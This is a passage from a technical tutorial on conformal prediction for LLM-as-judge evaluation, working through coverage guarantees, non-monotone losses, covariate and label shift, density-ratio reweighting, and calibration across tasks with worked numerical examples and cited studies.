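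The theorem is false, so a better proof cannot repair it. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, however confident it is, and the company sets α = 0.10. SCOPE accepts some verdicts whenever the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, which happens 11% of the time, and it may accept some in other cases too. The calibration set does not affect the judge's accuracy on new pairs, so 20% of the new verdicts SCOPE accepts are wrong, twice the promised rate.

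No other rule could provide the same guarantee either. Any rule that sometimes accepts verdicts does so after some pattern of right and wrong calibration verdicts, and a judge with uninformative confidence can produce that pattern by luck. *Trust or Escalate* avoids this problem because its guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a bad threshold. For the judge in the example, the method would withhold every verdict at least 90% of the time.

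Since the theorem gives no assurance, SCOPE's measured error rates are more informative than average coverage on random splits, which reaches its target by construction. They show that the rule worked on these benchmarks, where the judges' confidence was a useful guide. The risk is greatest when the rule accepts few verdicts. At α = 0.05, it accepted 1.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on MT-Bench. The rule needs at least 20 accepted pairs at that level, or 2% of the 1,000 calibration pairs, so it must have accepted nothing on some splits. If those splits count as zero error, the average error rate is lower than the error rate among accepted verdicts.

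### What holds for losses that rise and fall

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues had already shown that conformal risk control can fail by almost any amount when a stricter setting can increase the loss. With enough settings to choose from, a bad one will look safe by luck. They suggested replacing each item's loss with its highest loss at the current setting or any stricter one. For SCOPE, this would erase the credit for correct verdicts, because withholding them gives a loss of 0. The total could then never fall to −1, so SCOPE would withhold every verdict.

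Later work bounds the size of the failure. For IID data and m settings fixed in advance, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves that the average loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration items, and that no better rate is possible for this rule in general. With 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 calibration items and 0.018 for 10,000.

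These figures apply to SCOPE's loss once α is added to it, but the loss averages over all pairs, including withheld ones. To get a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, the company has to divide the excess by the acceptance rate. With 1,000 calibration pairs, 100 thresholds and half the verdicts accepted, the guaranteed limit is 0.10 + 0.056/0.5, or about 21%. This is the worst case the theorem allows, and it is far above what Badshah and colleagues measured.

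*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) treats the same problem of accepting only confident predictions. It gets smaller corrections from the stability of the rule, meaning how little the losses change when one calibration item is left out. With 1,000 ImageNet calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it, and a high-probability method accepted fewer predictions. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data, but leaves proving that this estimate is reliable to future work. The bound on the accuracy of accepted predictions, as printed, also omits the division by the acceptance rate, so the correction should be larger when the rule accepts few items.

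A company that is content with an average guarantee can avoid these difficulties by instead limiting the share of all pairs that receive accepted but wrong verdicts. Raising the threshold can never increase this share, so the original proof applies and exchangeability is enough. With 500 calibration pairs and a limit of 5%, the number of such verdicts plus one, divided by 501, must be at most 0.05. A threshold of 0.85 passes with 21/501, or 4.2%, and 0.80 fails with 33/501, or 6.6%. At 0.85 the company accepts about 56% of pairs, so a limit of 5% of all pairs corresponds to roughly 9% of accepted pairs, but only the 5% limit is guaranteed.

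## How much coverage a distribution shift costs and what reweighting recovers

Sooner or later, the company will apply its threshold to answers that differ from the calibration set. Suppose the judge and the human raters both use a scale from 0 to 100, and the company has human ratings for 1,000 answers, 800 to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. The threshold for 90% coverage is a gap of 10 points. Intervals of that size contain the human rating for 95% of easy answers and 70% of hard ones:

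0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

The next month the mix reverses, and 80% of the questions are hard. The judge is as good as before on each kind of question, but coverage falls to 75%:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75

### Coverage after a shift

The same calculation works for any shift. Let q be the threshold, and let F_cal(s) and F_test(s) be the probabilities that a calibration item and a test item, each with its true label, have a nonconformity score of at most s. A prediction set contains the true label exactly when the score is at most q, so coverage after the shift is F_test(q), and the loss is

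F_cal(q) − F_test(q)

In the example, coverage falls by the change in the mix times the difference in coverage between the two groups, (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.15.

The formula contains only scores, so coverage stays at 90% if the chatbot's users switch from English to French but the distribution of the judge's gaps stays the same. A shift can also raise coverage. If 95% of next month's questions were easy, coverage would be almost 94%.

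Large losses of coverage occur with real data too. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted how the Democratic vote in each American county changed between the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. They used the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to build 90% intervals for the other 1,957, as a forecaster might on election night. The intervals from ordinary conformal prediction contained the actual change in only 74.3% of those counties.

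### Bounds on the loss

The company can't compute F_test without human ratings of new answers, but it can limit the loss if it knows how far apart the two distributions are. Their total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. A miss is an event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance. As Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, point out, ordinary split conformal prediction therefore keeps coverage of at least

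1 − α − (total variation distance)

In the example, the distance is 0.6 because the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 80%. The bound guarantees only 30% coverage, far below the actual 75%, because it allows for a judge that always misses on the kind of answer that became more common.

Applying the argument to the scores alone gives a tighter bound. If the gaps for easy and hard answers have distributions 0.4 apart, the old and new scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 apart, and coverage is at least 66%. The improvement can be much greater for text. A program might distinguish this month's answers from last month's almost perfectly by their wording, even though the judge's errors have hardly changed. The full distributions are then nearly 1 apart, which makes the first bound useless, while the scores have barely shifted. But measuring the distance between scores requires human ratings of new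 answers, and a company that has those can count the misses directly.

Both bounds add a fixed amount to the miss rate, which is a serious weakness when α is small. If the company knows that no kind of answer has become more than B times as common, it can instead bound the miss rate by Bα. Here B is 4, so coverage is at least 60% for α = 0.10 and at least 96% for α = 0.01.

Barber and colleagues prove a bound that also applies when every item has its own distribution or the items depend on one another. The user gives each calibration item a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the test item has weight 1, and the threshold is the weighted quantile of the scores. Coverage is then at least

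1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores and its distribution after swapping calibration item i with the test item. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds for any weights fixed in advance. Otherwise, items that are probably unlike the test item should get low weights.

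For data that change over time, a natural choice is to shrink the weights by 1% with each step into the past. If the total variation distance between the test item and an earlier one grows by at most 0.0001 per step, Barber and colleagues' bound limits the loss of coverage to two percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly 300 items ago, the loss is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about five points. For a change only 100 items ago, the limit is about 37 points, because the items from before the change still have much of the weight.

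On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% and the version with these weights covered 89.0%. Shuffling the same data, which removes the drift, raised ordinary conformal prediction's coverage to 89.9%.

Weights based on age don't help the company with its reversed mix. All 1,000 calibration answers predate the change, so they have the same dᵢ. If the gap distributions for easy and hard answers are 0.4 apart, dᵢ is at least 0.24, because swapping a calibration answer with the new one changes the distribution of the last score by that much. The bound stays below 70% unless the weights are so small that the intervals cover the whole scale. The company needs weights that depend on what the answers are about.

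### Changes in the mix and changes in the labels

Whether such weights can work depends on what changed. Let x be everything the company knows about an answer before a person rates it, including the question, the text and the judge's rating, and let y be the human rating. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of x changes, but the distribution of y for any given x stays the same. Under *conditional shift*, the distribution of y for a given x changes, for example because new raters are stricter.

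The mix of questions and the way people rate answers can change together. Suppose the mix of easy and hard questions reverses, so that 80% are hard, and people's ratings on hard questions also become harder to predict, so that the old threshold covers 60% of hard answers instead of 70%. Coverage falls from 90% to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 67%. Of the 23 points lost, 15 come from the new mix and 8 from the new ratings. Unlabelled answers can reveal the change in the mix but not the change in ratings.

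Whether a shift counts as covariate or conditional also depends on what the company records. If it records only whether a question is easy or hard, and this month's hard questions are harder than last month's, the distribution of ratings within the "hard" group changes, which is conditional shift with respect to the recorded variable. Recording more detail about the questions might turn this back into covariate shift, but it also makes the change in the mix of questions harder to estimate.

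### Weighting the calibration scores

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee when only the mix of items changes. The method uses the *density ratio* w(x), which measures how common an item is in the test distribution relative to the calibration distribution. For the company, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for easy answers and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for hard ones.

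Under covariate shift, an observer who sees the items in random order can identify the new one more often than chance. Suppose 80% of old answers are easy and 80% of new answers are hard, and the observer sees an easy answer and a hard one, knowing that one is old and the other new. The relative probability that the hard answer is the new one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the easy answer. The odds are 16 to 1, which is the ratio of the two answers' weights.

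For n + 1 items, let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of x in the calibration and test distributions. If item i is the new one, the probability of the data is

q(xᵢ) × [product of p(xⱼ) over all j ≠ i] × [product of p(yⱼ | xⱼ) over all j]

Since q(xᵢ) = w(xᵢ)p(xᵢ), this equals w(xᵢ) times a quantity that is the same for every i. So item i is the new one with probability

w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁))

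This step assumes there is no conditional shift. If the labels of new items followed a different conditional distribution, the last product would depend on which item was new, and the weights would be wrong.

The new item's score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with these probabilities. It is at most their weighted (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α. The company doesn't know the new score, so the method treats it as infinite. This is harmless, because moving a score that already lies above the threshold even higher leaves the threshold where it was. The procedure is:

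1. Give each calibration score the weight w(xᵢ).
2. Give the test item its own weight w(xₙ₊₁), placed at infinity.
3. Set the threshold to the smallest score such that the calibration scores up to and including it have at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rank rule. The company's gaps might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Gap at most | Easy answers (of 800) | Hard answers (of 200) | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
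|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 761 | 140 | 901 | 750.25 |
| 16 | 781 | 170 | 951 | 875.25 |
| 17 | 784 | 175 | 959 | 896 |
| 18 | 786 | 176 | 962 | 900.5 |
| 19 | 788 | 178 | 966 | 909 |

The ordinary rule sets the threshold at the 901st smallest gap, which is 10. Calibration answers with gaps of 10 or less have a combined weight of 750.25 out of 1,000, which matches the fall to 75% coverage. If the new answer is hard, the total weight is 1,004, and the threshold rises to 19, the smallest gap at which the combined weight reaches 0.9 × 1,004 = 903.6. If the new answer is easy, the combined weight has to reach 900.225, and the threshold is 18. For an answer that the judge rates 50, the interval therefore widens from 40 to 60 under the ordinary rule to 31 to 69 if the answer is hard, or 32 to 68 if it is easy. With the new thresholds, coverage is about 91% if new answers resemble the calibration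 answers within each group.

With only two groups, the company could instead compute a separate threshold for each, as it did for billing and medication. It would then get 90% coverage for any mix without needing to know the ratio, and easy answers would keep their short intervals. Weighting becomes useful when the mix changes along many features at once and the groups would be too small to calibrate separately.

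### Effective sample size

The 200 hard answers now have 80% of the weight, so the threshold depends mostly on them. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, expresses the loss of precision as an effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The company's effective sample size is 1,000²/(800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16) = 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is 0.009 with 1,000 equally weighted answers and would be 0.017 with 308. Calculating it directly from the table gives about 0.018, so the rule of thumb is close in this case.

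The company could instead collect human ratings of about 308 new answers, which would give roughly the same precision as reweighting its 1,000 old ones. The new ratings would not require a density ratio, and they would also reflect any change in how people rate.

### What reweighting needs

The guarantee assumes that the company knows the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't affect the result. The company usually has to estimate the ratio from unlabelled answers, for example by training a classifier to tell new answers from calibration answers. If the classifier assigns an answer probability p of being new, the answer's weight is p/(1 − p).

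Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and averaged coverage over 5,000 random splits, with a 90% target:

| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, known ratio | shifted | 90.8% |
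| Weighted, ratio from logistic regression | shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, ratio from random forests | shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without, but the difference almost disappeared when the unweighted method had only as many calibration items as the weighted method's effective sample size. The test was favorable to reweighting, because the data had only five variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes estimated a probability of 1 that an item came from the test set, which would give it an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

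Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bound the cost of getting the ratio wrong. If the estimated weights ŵ average 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(x) − w(x)|

where the average E is also over the calibration distribution. Suppose the company thinks that 60% of new questions are hard, when the true share is 80%. Its weights are 0.5 and 3 instead of 0.25 and 4, and the bound allows a loss of 20 points. With the gaps in the table, the thresholds would be 16 for easy answers and 17 for hard ones, and coverage would be about 89.5%. A rough correction in the right direction can recover most of the loss, although the theorem doesn't promise it.

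Estimating a density ratio for whole texts is harder than estimating one proportion. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) consider direct estimation from text infeasible. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, they weight calibration prompts by a ratio estimated from numerical summaries of the prompts' meaning, but even these summaries typically have 384 to 1,024 dimensions. They also warn that a very large weight on the test item makes its prediction set useless. For the company's 1,000 answers and α = 0.10, this happens once the test item's ratio exceeds about 111, because the point at infinity then has more than 10% of the total weight and the interval covers the whole scale.

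A company can avoid much of this difficulty if it has good reason to think that the shift comes from a change in a simple variable, such as topic. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if the mix of topics changes but the answers within each topic keep the same distribution, the ratio for the full text equals the ratio for the topic. The weights of 0.25 and 4 rely on this assumption and would be wrong if the new hard questions differed from the old ones.

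The calibration set must also contain every kind of item that the test distribution contains, a condition called *overlap*. If none of the 1,000 answers dealt with medication, the ratio for a medication answer would be infinite, and so would its threshold. The infinite threshold would correctly reflect the missing data, but an estimated ratio might not. A classifier trained on few medication answers could give one a moderate weight, and the company would then get a short interval based on answers about other subjects.

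Very large ratios are a problem even when overlap holds, because a few calibration items can determine the threshold. Wang and Goel propose capping the weights at B while estimating them, then raising the coverage target to offset the bias. The required increase is the average amount by which the true weights exceed B. In one of their examples, the ratio has infinite variance, but a cap of 10 requires an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. In the company's example, a cap of 2 would require an increase of 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 0.4, which would raise the target to 130% and leave the whole scale as the only valid interval. Capping therefore suits shifts in which large ratios are rare.

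Wang and Goel tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating on some locations and testing on others. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 80% coverage target on average. Weighting came close to 80% with or without a cap, but coverage varied less with the cap. Caps of 40 and 80, however, led to significant undercoverage.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard covariate shift also requires a test distribution that doesn't depend on the calibration data. Suppose the company sees from its calibration ratings that the judge does well on tax questions, so it starts sending more of them to the chatbot. The calibration ratings have then influenced the new mix of questions, and the proof no longer applies as it stands.

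Reweighting can handle one kind of conditional shift, called *label shift*, in which the share of each label changes but items with the same label look the same as before. This might happen if the chatbot starts giving more bad answers of a familiar kind. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas with a version of reweighting for this case. Its weights depend on the human rating instead of the answer, so the company has to know or estimate how common each rating has become.

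### No useful guarantee without a limit on conditional shift

If the company has no human labels from the new distribution and isn't willing to assume anything about how they have changed, no method can help much. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, whose own method allows for uncertain group proportions, give a short proof for binary labels. Suppose the labels are "A is better" and "B is better", and consider two possibilities: on the new items, people always prefer A, or they always prefer B. The old data and the unlabelled new items are the same in both cases, so the method produces the same sets. If it guarantees coverage of 1 − α in both cases, then

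P(the set contains A) ≥ 1 − α and P(the set contains B) ≥ 1 − α

average set size = P(the set contains A) + P(the set contains B) ≥ 2(1 − α)

If the company assumes no connection between the old labels and the new ones, prediction sets at α = 0.10 must contain at least 1.8 of the two labels on average. For five ratings the minimum is 4.5, the same as for a method that guarantees coverage for every individual answer. More calibration data doesn't lower these minimums, because the old labels then provide no information about the new ones.

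The bound limits only what a method can guarantee in every case, so a method that returns small sets may still have good coverage if people's preferences haven't changed. The company can also assume a limit on the change instead of assuming no change. If conditional shift moves the label distribution for a typical item by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, coverage falls by at most five percentage points. If the density ratios are known, a company that wants 90% coverage could then aim for 95%. Unlabelled answers can't show whether 0.05 is a reasonable limit, but even a modest number of new human labels would provide some evidence.

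### The price of estimated weights

Even when labels haven't changed, a strict guarantee with estimated weights can require far more data than one with known weights. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for systems that accept some answers and withhold others. On the new distribution, the error rate among accepted answers must be at most α and the acceptance rate must be at least β. The method uses labelled old items and unlabelled new ones to either certify a particular confidence threshold or refuse to certify. The probability that it issues a false certificate must be at most δ.

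The version with estimated weights first sorts items into groups and assumes the density ratio is constant within each. It then estimates each group's ratio, calculates how large the estimation error could be, and requires the error test to pass by at least that margin.

In a simulation with 1,024 settings, the method issued certificates in 583 when given the weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. Neither version issued a false certificate. A simpler plug-in rule without the method's guarantee issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and a statistical test found too many false ones in 662 of them. The refusals therefore partly reflect real uncertainty, but the safety margin is also very conservative.

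In one setting, Liu and colleagues measured how much data each version needed:

| | Known weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| First certificates | 4,096 items | 524,288 items |
| Certificates in every run | 16,384 items | 1,048,576 items |

The second version needed 64 times as much data to certify reliably. Estimating the weights explains only part of this increase, because the two versions also differ in how they divide the tolerated error probability and how they test the acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the factor of 64 as an upper limit on the increase due to estimating weights.

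The method certified less often as the number of groups grew. With about a million items, it always certified with 4 groups, certified in 72% of runs with 8, and never certified with 16 or more. With about four million, it certified with 32 groups but not with 64. Some grouping is unavoidable, however. Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid method can certify reliably in all cases where a certificate would be justified, even with unlimited data. A company therefore has to group its answers coarsely enough to estimate the ratios and finely enough that the ratio is constant within each group.

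Another experiment tested the method on a real change of domain. It used two language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) for calibration and their answers to questions about news stories (NewsQA) for testing. The target was to accept at least 60% of answers, with at most 10% of those wrong. The method issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 runs. Labels for the news questions later showed that, at a 10% error rate, the weaker model could have answered only about 5% of them and the stronger one about 21%. Neither model could meet the target, so better estimates of the weights would not have produced a certificate.

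## Calibration and test items from different tasks

Answering questions about Wikipedia articles and answering questions about news stories are similar tasks, since both require a short answer found in a text. Companies often use a judge on tasks that differ much more. Suppose the company calibrated its judge on support answers, and its chatbot now also summarizes contracts. All 299 human ratings are of support answers, and the company wants to keep its threshold of one point.

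### How a new task changes a judge's errors

Suppose the company records each question's difficulty, the answer's length, and the judge's rating. The table shows what kind of shift each change would then be.

| What changes | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | More questions are hard, but the judge errs on hard questions as it did before | Covariate |
| Answer length | Summaries are longer, and the judge overrates long answers as much as before | Covariate |
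| Rubric | A one-line answer earned a 5 for brevity and now earns a 2 for completeness | Conditional |
| Use of the scale | The judge's 4 used to match a human 4 and now usually matches a 3 | Conditional |

Recording more detail doesn't solve the problem. If the company records the full text, no support answer looks like a contract summary, so the tasks don't overlap and reweighting is impossible. If it records only a few general features, the tasks overlap, but answers with the same features probably get different human ratings depending on the task.

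Changing the rubric can make a calibrated threshold invalid even when the texts stay the same. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini's ratings of the same summaries were much further from the human ratings on fluency than on relevance. A threshold calibrated on relevance would be far too small for fluency, and weighting the texts could not correct it.

Benchmarks with automatic labels have the same problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) lists the rules that define a correct answer in eight of them. In school mathematics the last number has to match, in programming the code has to pass its tests, and in dialogue summaries the wording has to overlap enough with a reference. A judge that gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct is predicting something different in each case.

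Afrin and Shihab point out that reweighting may fail to restore good results because the tasks don't overlap, the estimated density ratio is wrong, or the sample is too small, so a failure doesn't by itself show that labels have changed.

### Transfers between seven benchmarks

Shihab and Afrin measured how well calibration on one task works on another. They used eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, which are much weaker than current models, and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, exam questions, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, common misconceptions and dialogue summaries. The label was whether an answer was correct, so a prediction set could contain "correct", "incorrect" or both. The study used no human ratings. They calibrated each judge on one benchmark and tested it on another, for all 42 ordered pairs of benchmarks. This gave 336 transfers, each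 with 120 calibration items and 140 test items.

With a 90% target and no adjustment, coverage averaged 88.2% but fell below 90% in 128 transfers. Some of these shortfalls are due to chance, because with so few items coverage would vary by three or four points even without a shift. But many must have been larger, because the other 208 transfers averaged at least 90%, so the 128 can have averaged at most 85.3%. If the 208 averaged 95%, the 128 averaged only 77%.

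### Allowing for uncertain group shares

Shihab and Afrin's own method, confidence-set weighted conformal prediction (CS-WCP), is a cautious form of weighted conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Sort the items into a few groups without looking at their labels. In these transfers, a clustering program formed three groups based on wording.
2. Count the groups in unlabelled samples from both tasks, and compute a confidence interval for each group's share.
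3. Turn these intervals into a range for each group's density ratio.
4. Keep a label if any combination of ratios within the ranges would keep it.

The last step is quick to compute. For each label, the method uses the upper end of the range for groups that favor keeping the label and the lower end for the others.

Suppose the company checks 100 old and 100 new answers, and finds 20 hard questions among the old and 80 among the new. The 95% intervals for these shares are 12.7% to 29.2% and 70.8% to 87.3%. Hard questions have therefore become between 70.8/29.2 = 2.4 and 87.3/12.7 = 6.9 times as common. When the company assumed a ratio of exactly 4, its threshold for a hard answer was a gap of 19, which covered 178 of the 200 hard calibration answers. With CS-WCP, the threshold has to cover 180, only two more, so the extra caution makes little difference here.

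The method guarantees coverage of 1 − α minus three terms: the chance that the intervals miss a true share, any change in the mix within groups, and any conditional shift. Unlabelled data can limit only the first.

For comparison, Shihab and Afrin also constructed 336 shifts in which only the mix changed. Most combined answers from three language models in different proportions, such as 60%, 20% and 20%, so no density ratio was above 3. The table gives average coverage, the number of transfers with coverage below 90%, and the average set size out of 2. "Group weights" is a simpler method that uses a single estimate of each share.

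| Method | Real task changes | Constructed mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, α = 0.10 | 88.2%, 128 short, size 1.61 | 95.4%, 44 short, size 1.65 |
| Unadjusted, α = 0.02 | 97.1%, 31 short, size 1.88 | 99.1%, 1 short, size 1.86 |
| Group weights, α = 0.10 | 95.1%, 59 short, size 1.84 | 96.4%, 28 short, size 1.70 |
| Group weights, α = 0.075 | 97.0%, 38 short, size 1.89 | 97.5%, 8 short, size 1.76 |
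| CS-WCP, α = 0.10 | 96.2%, 48 short, size 1.87 | 97.3%, 13 short, size 1.74 |

CS-WCP raised coverage on real task changes to 96.2% and cut the shortfalls from 128 to 48. But its average set size was 1.87, so only about 13% of the sets contained a single label, assuming almost none were empty. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all the misses, 3.8% of items, fell within that 13%, and about 29% of the single-label sets were wrong. Without any adjustment, 39% of the sets had a single label and about 30% of those were wrong, so CS-WCP gave far fewer definite verdicts and hardly improved their reliability.

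Ordinary conformal prediction with α = 0.02 and group weights with α = 0.075 both had fewer shortfalls than CS-WCP, with sets of almost the same size. A company couldn't have known in advance that these levels would work, whereas the sample counts determine how conservative CS-WCP is. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from larger sets.

On the constructed mixtures, even the unadjusted method exceeded its target, probably because the judges' scores had many ties. Weights based on the true shares left 27 shortfalls and weights based on estimated shares left 28, so uncertainty about the shares, which CS-WCP is designed to handle, was not the main difficulty.

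### Why estimated shares cost so little

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, by Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), explains why uncertainty about the shares matters so little. The method pools the calibration scores after giving each group its share in the new data, then takes the 90% point of the result. If group k has share q_k in the new data and n_k calibration items, coverage is at least

1 − α − (the largest q_k/n_k)

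The company has 800 easy and 200 hard answers, and the new shares are 20% and 80%. The largest ratio is therefore 0.8/200, so coverage is at least 89.6%. If the company has to estimate the new shares from m unlabelled answers, the bound falls by another 1/(m + 1), or about one percentage point for 100 answers. The drop is this small because the new answer is one more draw from the same mix, and adding it to those 100 would change the shares by at most 1/101.

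Very small groups can reduce coverage more. In a worst-case example with five equally common groups, one of which has a single calibration item, coverage is 70% instead of the 80% target.

The method can also work when a few items come from a group with no calibration data. If contract summaries make up 5% of new answers and the company has no ratings for them, it can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% (0.90/0.95) of the other answers, even if its intervals miss every summary. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that if such groups make up more than 10% of new answers and the labels are unbounded numbers, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every distribution with intervals of finite average length.

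All of this assumes that answers in the same group behave alike in both tasks. Shihab and Afrin did not test the full method, but their group weights rely on the same assumption.

### What labels from the new task add

Shihab and Afrin checked this assumption with 120 labelled items from each task. If only the mix of groups has changed, the share of correct answers within each group should be the same in both tasks. Their audit rejected this in 71 of the 336 real transfers and in none of the constructed ones. A rejection can mean either that the labels changed or that the groups were too coarse.

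The audit can also put a lower limit on the total of the terms that CS-WCP's guarantee leaves open. For each group, it multiplies half the group's share of the new items by the gap between the confidence intervals for the share of correct answers on the old and new tasks. Suppose a group makes up at least 40% of new items, and the intervals are 70% to 85% for the old task and 40% to 55% for the new one. The limit is then ½ × 0.40 × 0.15, or three percentage points. It was above zero in 16 real transfers, and in three after correction for the number of tests. The highest was 7.4 points.

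The other 265 transfers may not have satisfied the assumption. If a group has 40 audit items and half are correct, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 34% to 66%, so the audit can easily miss a large change.

With 60 labels from the new task to tune the group weights, coverage rose to 98.4% and only 11 transfers fell short. The average set size also rose, to 1.92, so only about 8% of items got a definite verdict. The company could simply calibrate on the 60 new labels alone, as it did with its 60 medication answers. That would give the ordinary 90% guarantee without assuming anything about how the tasks are related. Shihab and Afrin don't report this comparison, which would show whether the old labels were still useful.

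A company probably can't avoid this work by comparing how often the chatbot is right on each task. Afrin and Shihab tested this accuracy gap as a warning sign for a related problem, in which a correction to a judge's stated probabilities is fitted on one task and used on another. The gap's correlation with the resulting error was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. They also prove that two new tasks can have the same accuracy gap even though the correction is perfect on one and off by 50 percentage points on the other. Measuring the gap requires labels from the new task anyway, and those labels are more useful for fitting a new correction. A correction fitted on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for one fitted on the old task.

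### Weighting by the closeness of prompts

Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP), by Lin and colleagues, weights calibration items by a density ratio that a classifier estimates from prompt embeddings. It uses no groups and no labels from the new task.

DS-CP replaces the test item's weight with the largest calibration weight to keep an unusual test item from making its prediction set useless. All prompts in a batch then share one threshold.

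Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with 16 open models from families such as Llama 2 and Falcon. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs per model. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs missed the target. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model but made the prediction sets moderately larger. The results were similar with three ways of representing the prompts and three kinds of classifier.

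The models in this experiment answered MMLU questions and did not judge each other's output. The label was the correct option, so no rubric or human rating scale could change between subjects. The results are encouraging for changes of topic, but they don't cover the conditional shifts that are likely when a judge changes tasks.

DS-CP helped most where ordinary coverage was lowest, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that it does more than enlarge every set. But enlarging every set could produce the same pattern, because a pair with 70% coverage has more room to improve than one with 97%. Comparing DS-CP with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter error level would help settle this, as a similar comparison did for CS-WCP.

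The coverage bound for DS-CP has the same form as Barber and colleagues' bound for non-exchangeable data. It allows only a small loss of coverage if the judge's errors are similar in both tasks, even when the prompts look very different. The bound becomes loose when the scores change sharply between tasks, and the company can't measure that change without new labels.

A simpler version of the bound compares the score distributions of individual prompts, and it can be loose even without any shift. An exam question has one right answer, so a fixed model's score on it is a fixed number. If two questions have different scores, their score distributions are as far apart as two distributions can be, so the bound gives no guarantee.

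The prediction sets are less informative when the effective sample size is small, which happens when a few calibration items have most of the weight. The paper's formulas imply that, at a 90% target, every set contains all the labels if the effective sample size is below 9. This can't happen if the effective sample size is 81 or more.

### Treating tasks as the exchangeable unit

If the new task has no labels and shares no groups with the old one, the company can only learn from how its judge's errors varied across earlier tasks. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) treats each group of data, here a task, as a random draw from a population of groups. Its simplest method picks one item at random from each calibration task. These items and an item from the new task are exchangeable, so the rank proof applies to them.

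Since a finite threshold at a 90% target takes at least nine gaps, and each task supplies only one, the company needs at least nine calibration tasks, however many items each one contains. Ten thousand ratings per task would describe eight tasks very precisely, but they would say little about how different another task might be. (The theorem by Dunn and colleagues requires more than nine because their rule also keeps labels whose p-value is exactly α.)

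Picking one item per task wastes most of the data and makes the result depend on chance. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 items, the upper end of one interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 depending on which items were picked. Averaging over 100 random picks narrowed that range to 2.4 to 2.7.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses every item. It assumes *hierarchical exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the tasks, or the items within a task, doesn't change the joint distribution. Items from different tasks need not be interchangeable, so two contract summaries can resemble each other more than either resembles a support answer. With K calibration tasks, each task gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its items, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands for the new task. The threshold is the 90th percentile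 of this weighted distribution. Coverage is at least 90% and, if no scores from different tasks are tied, at most 90% + 2/(K + 1).

The infinite score forces the threshold to cover more than 90% of the calibration errors when each task counts equally:

| Calibration tasks | Share of errors that the threshold must cover |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | no finite threshold |
| 9 | 100% |
| 10 | 99% |
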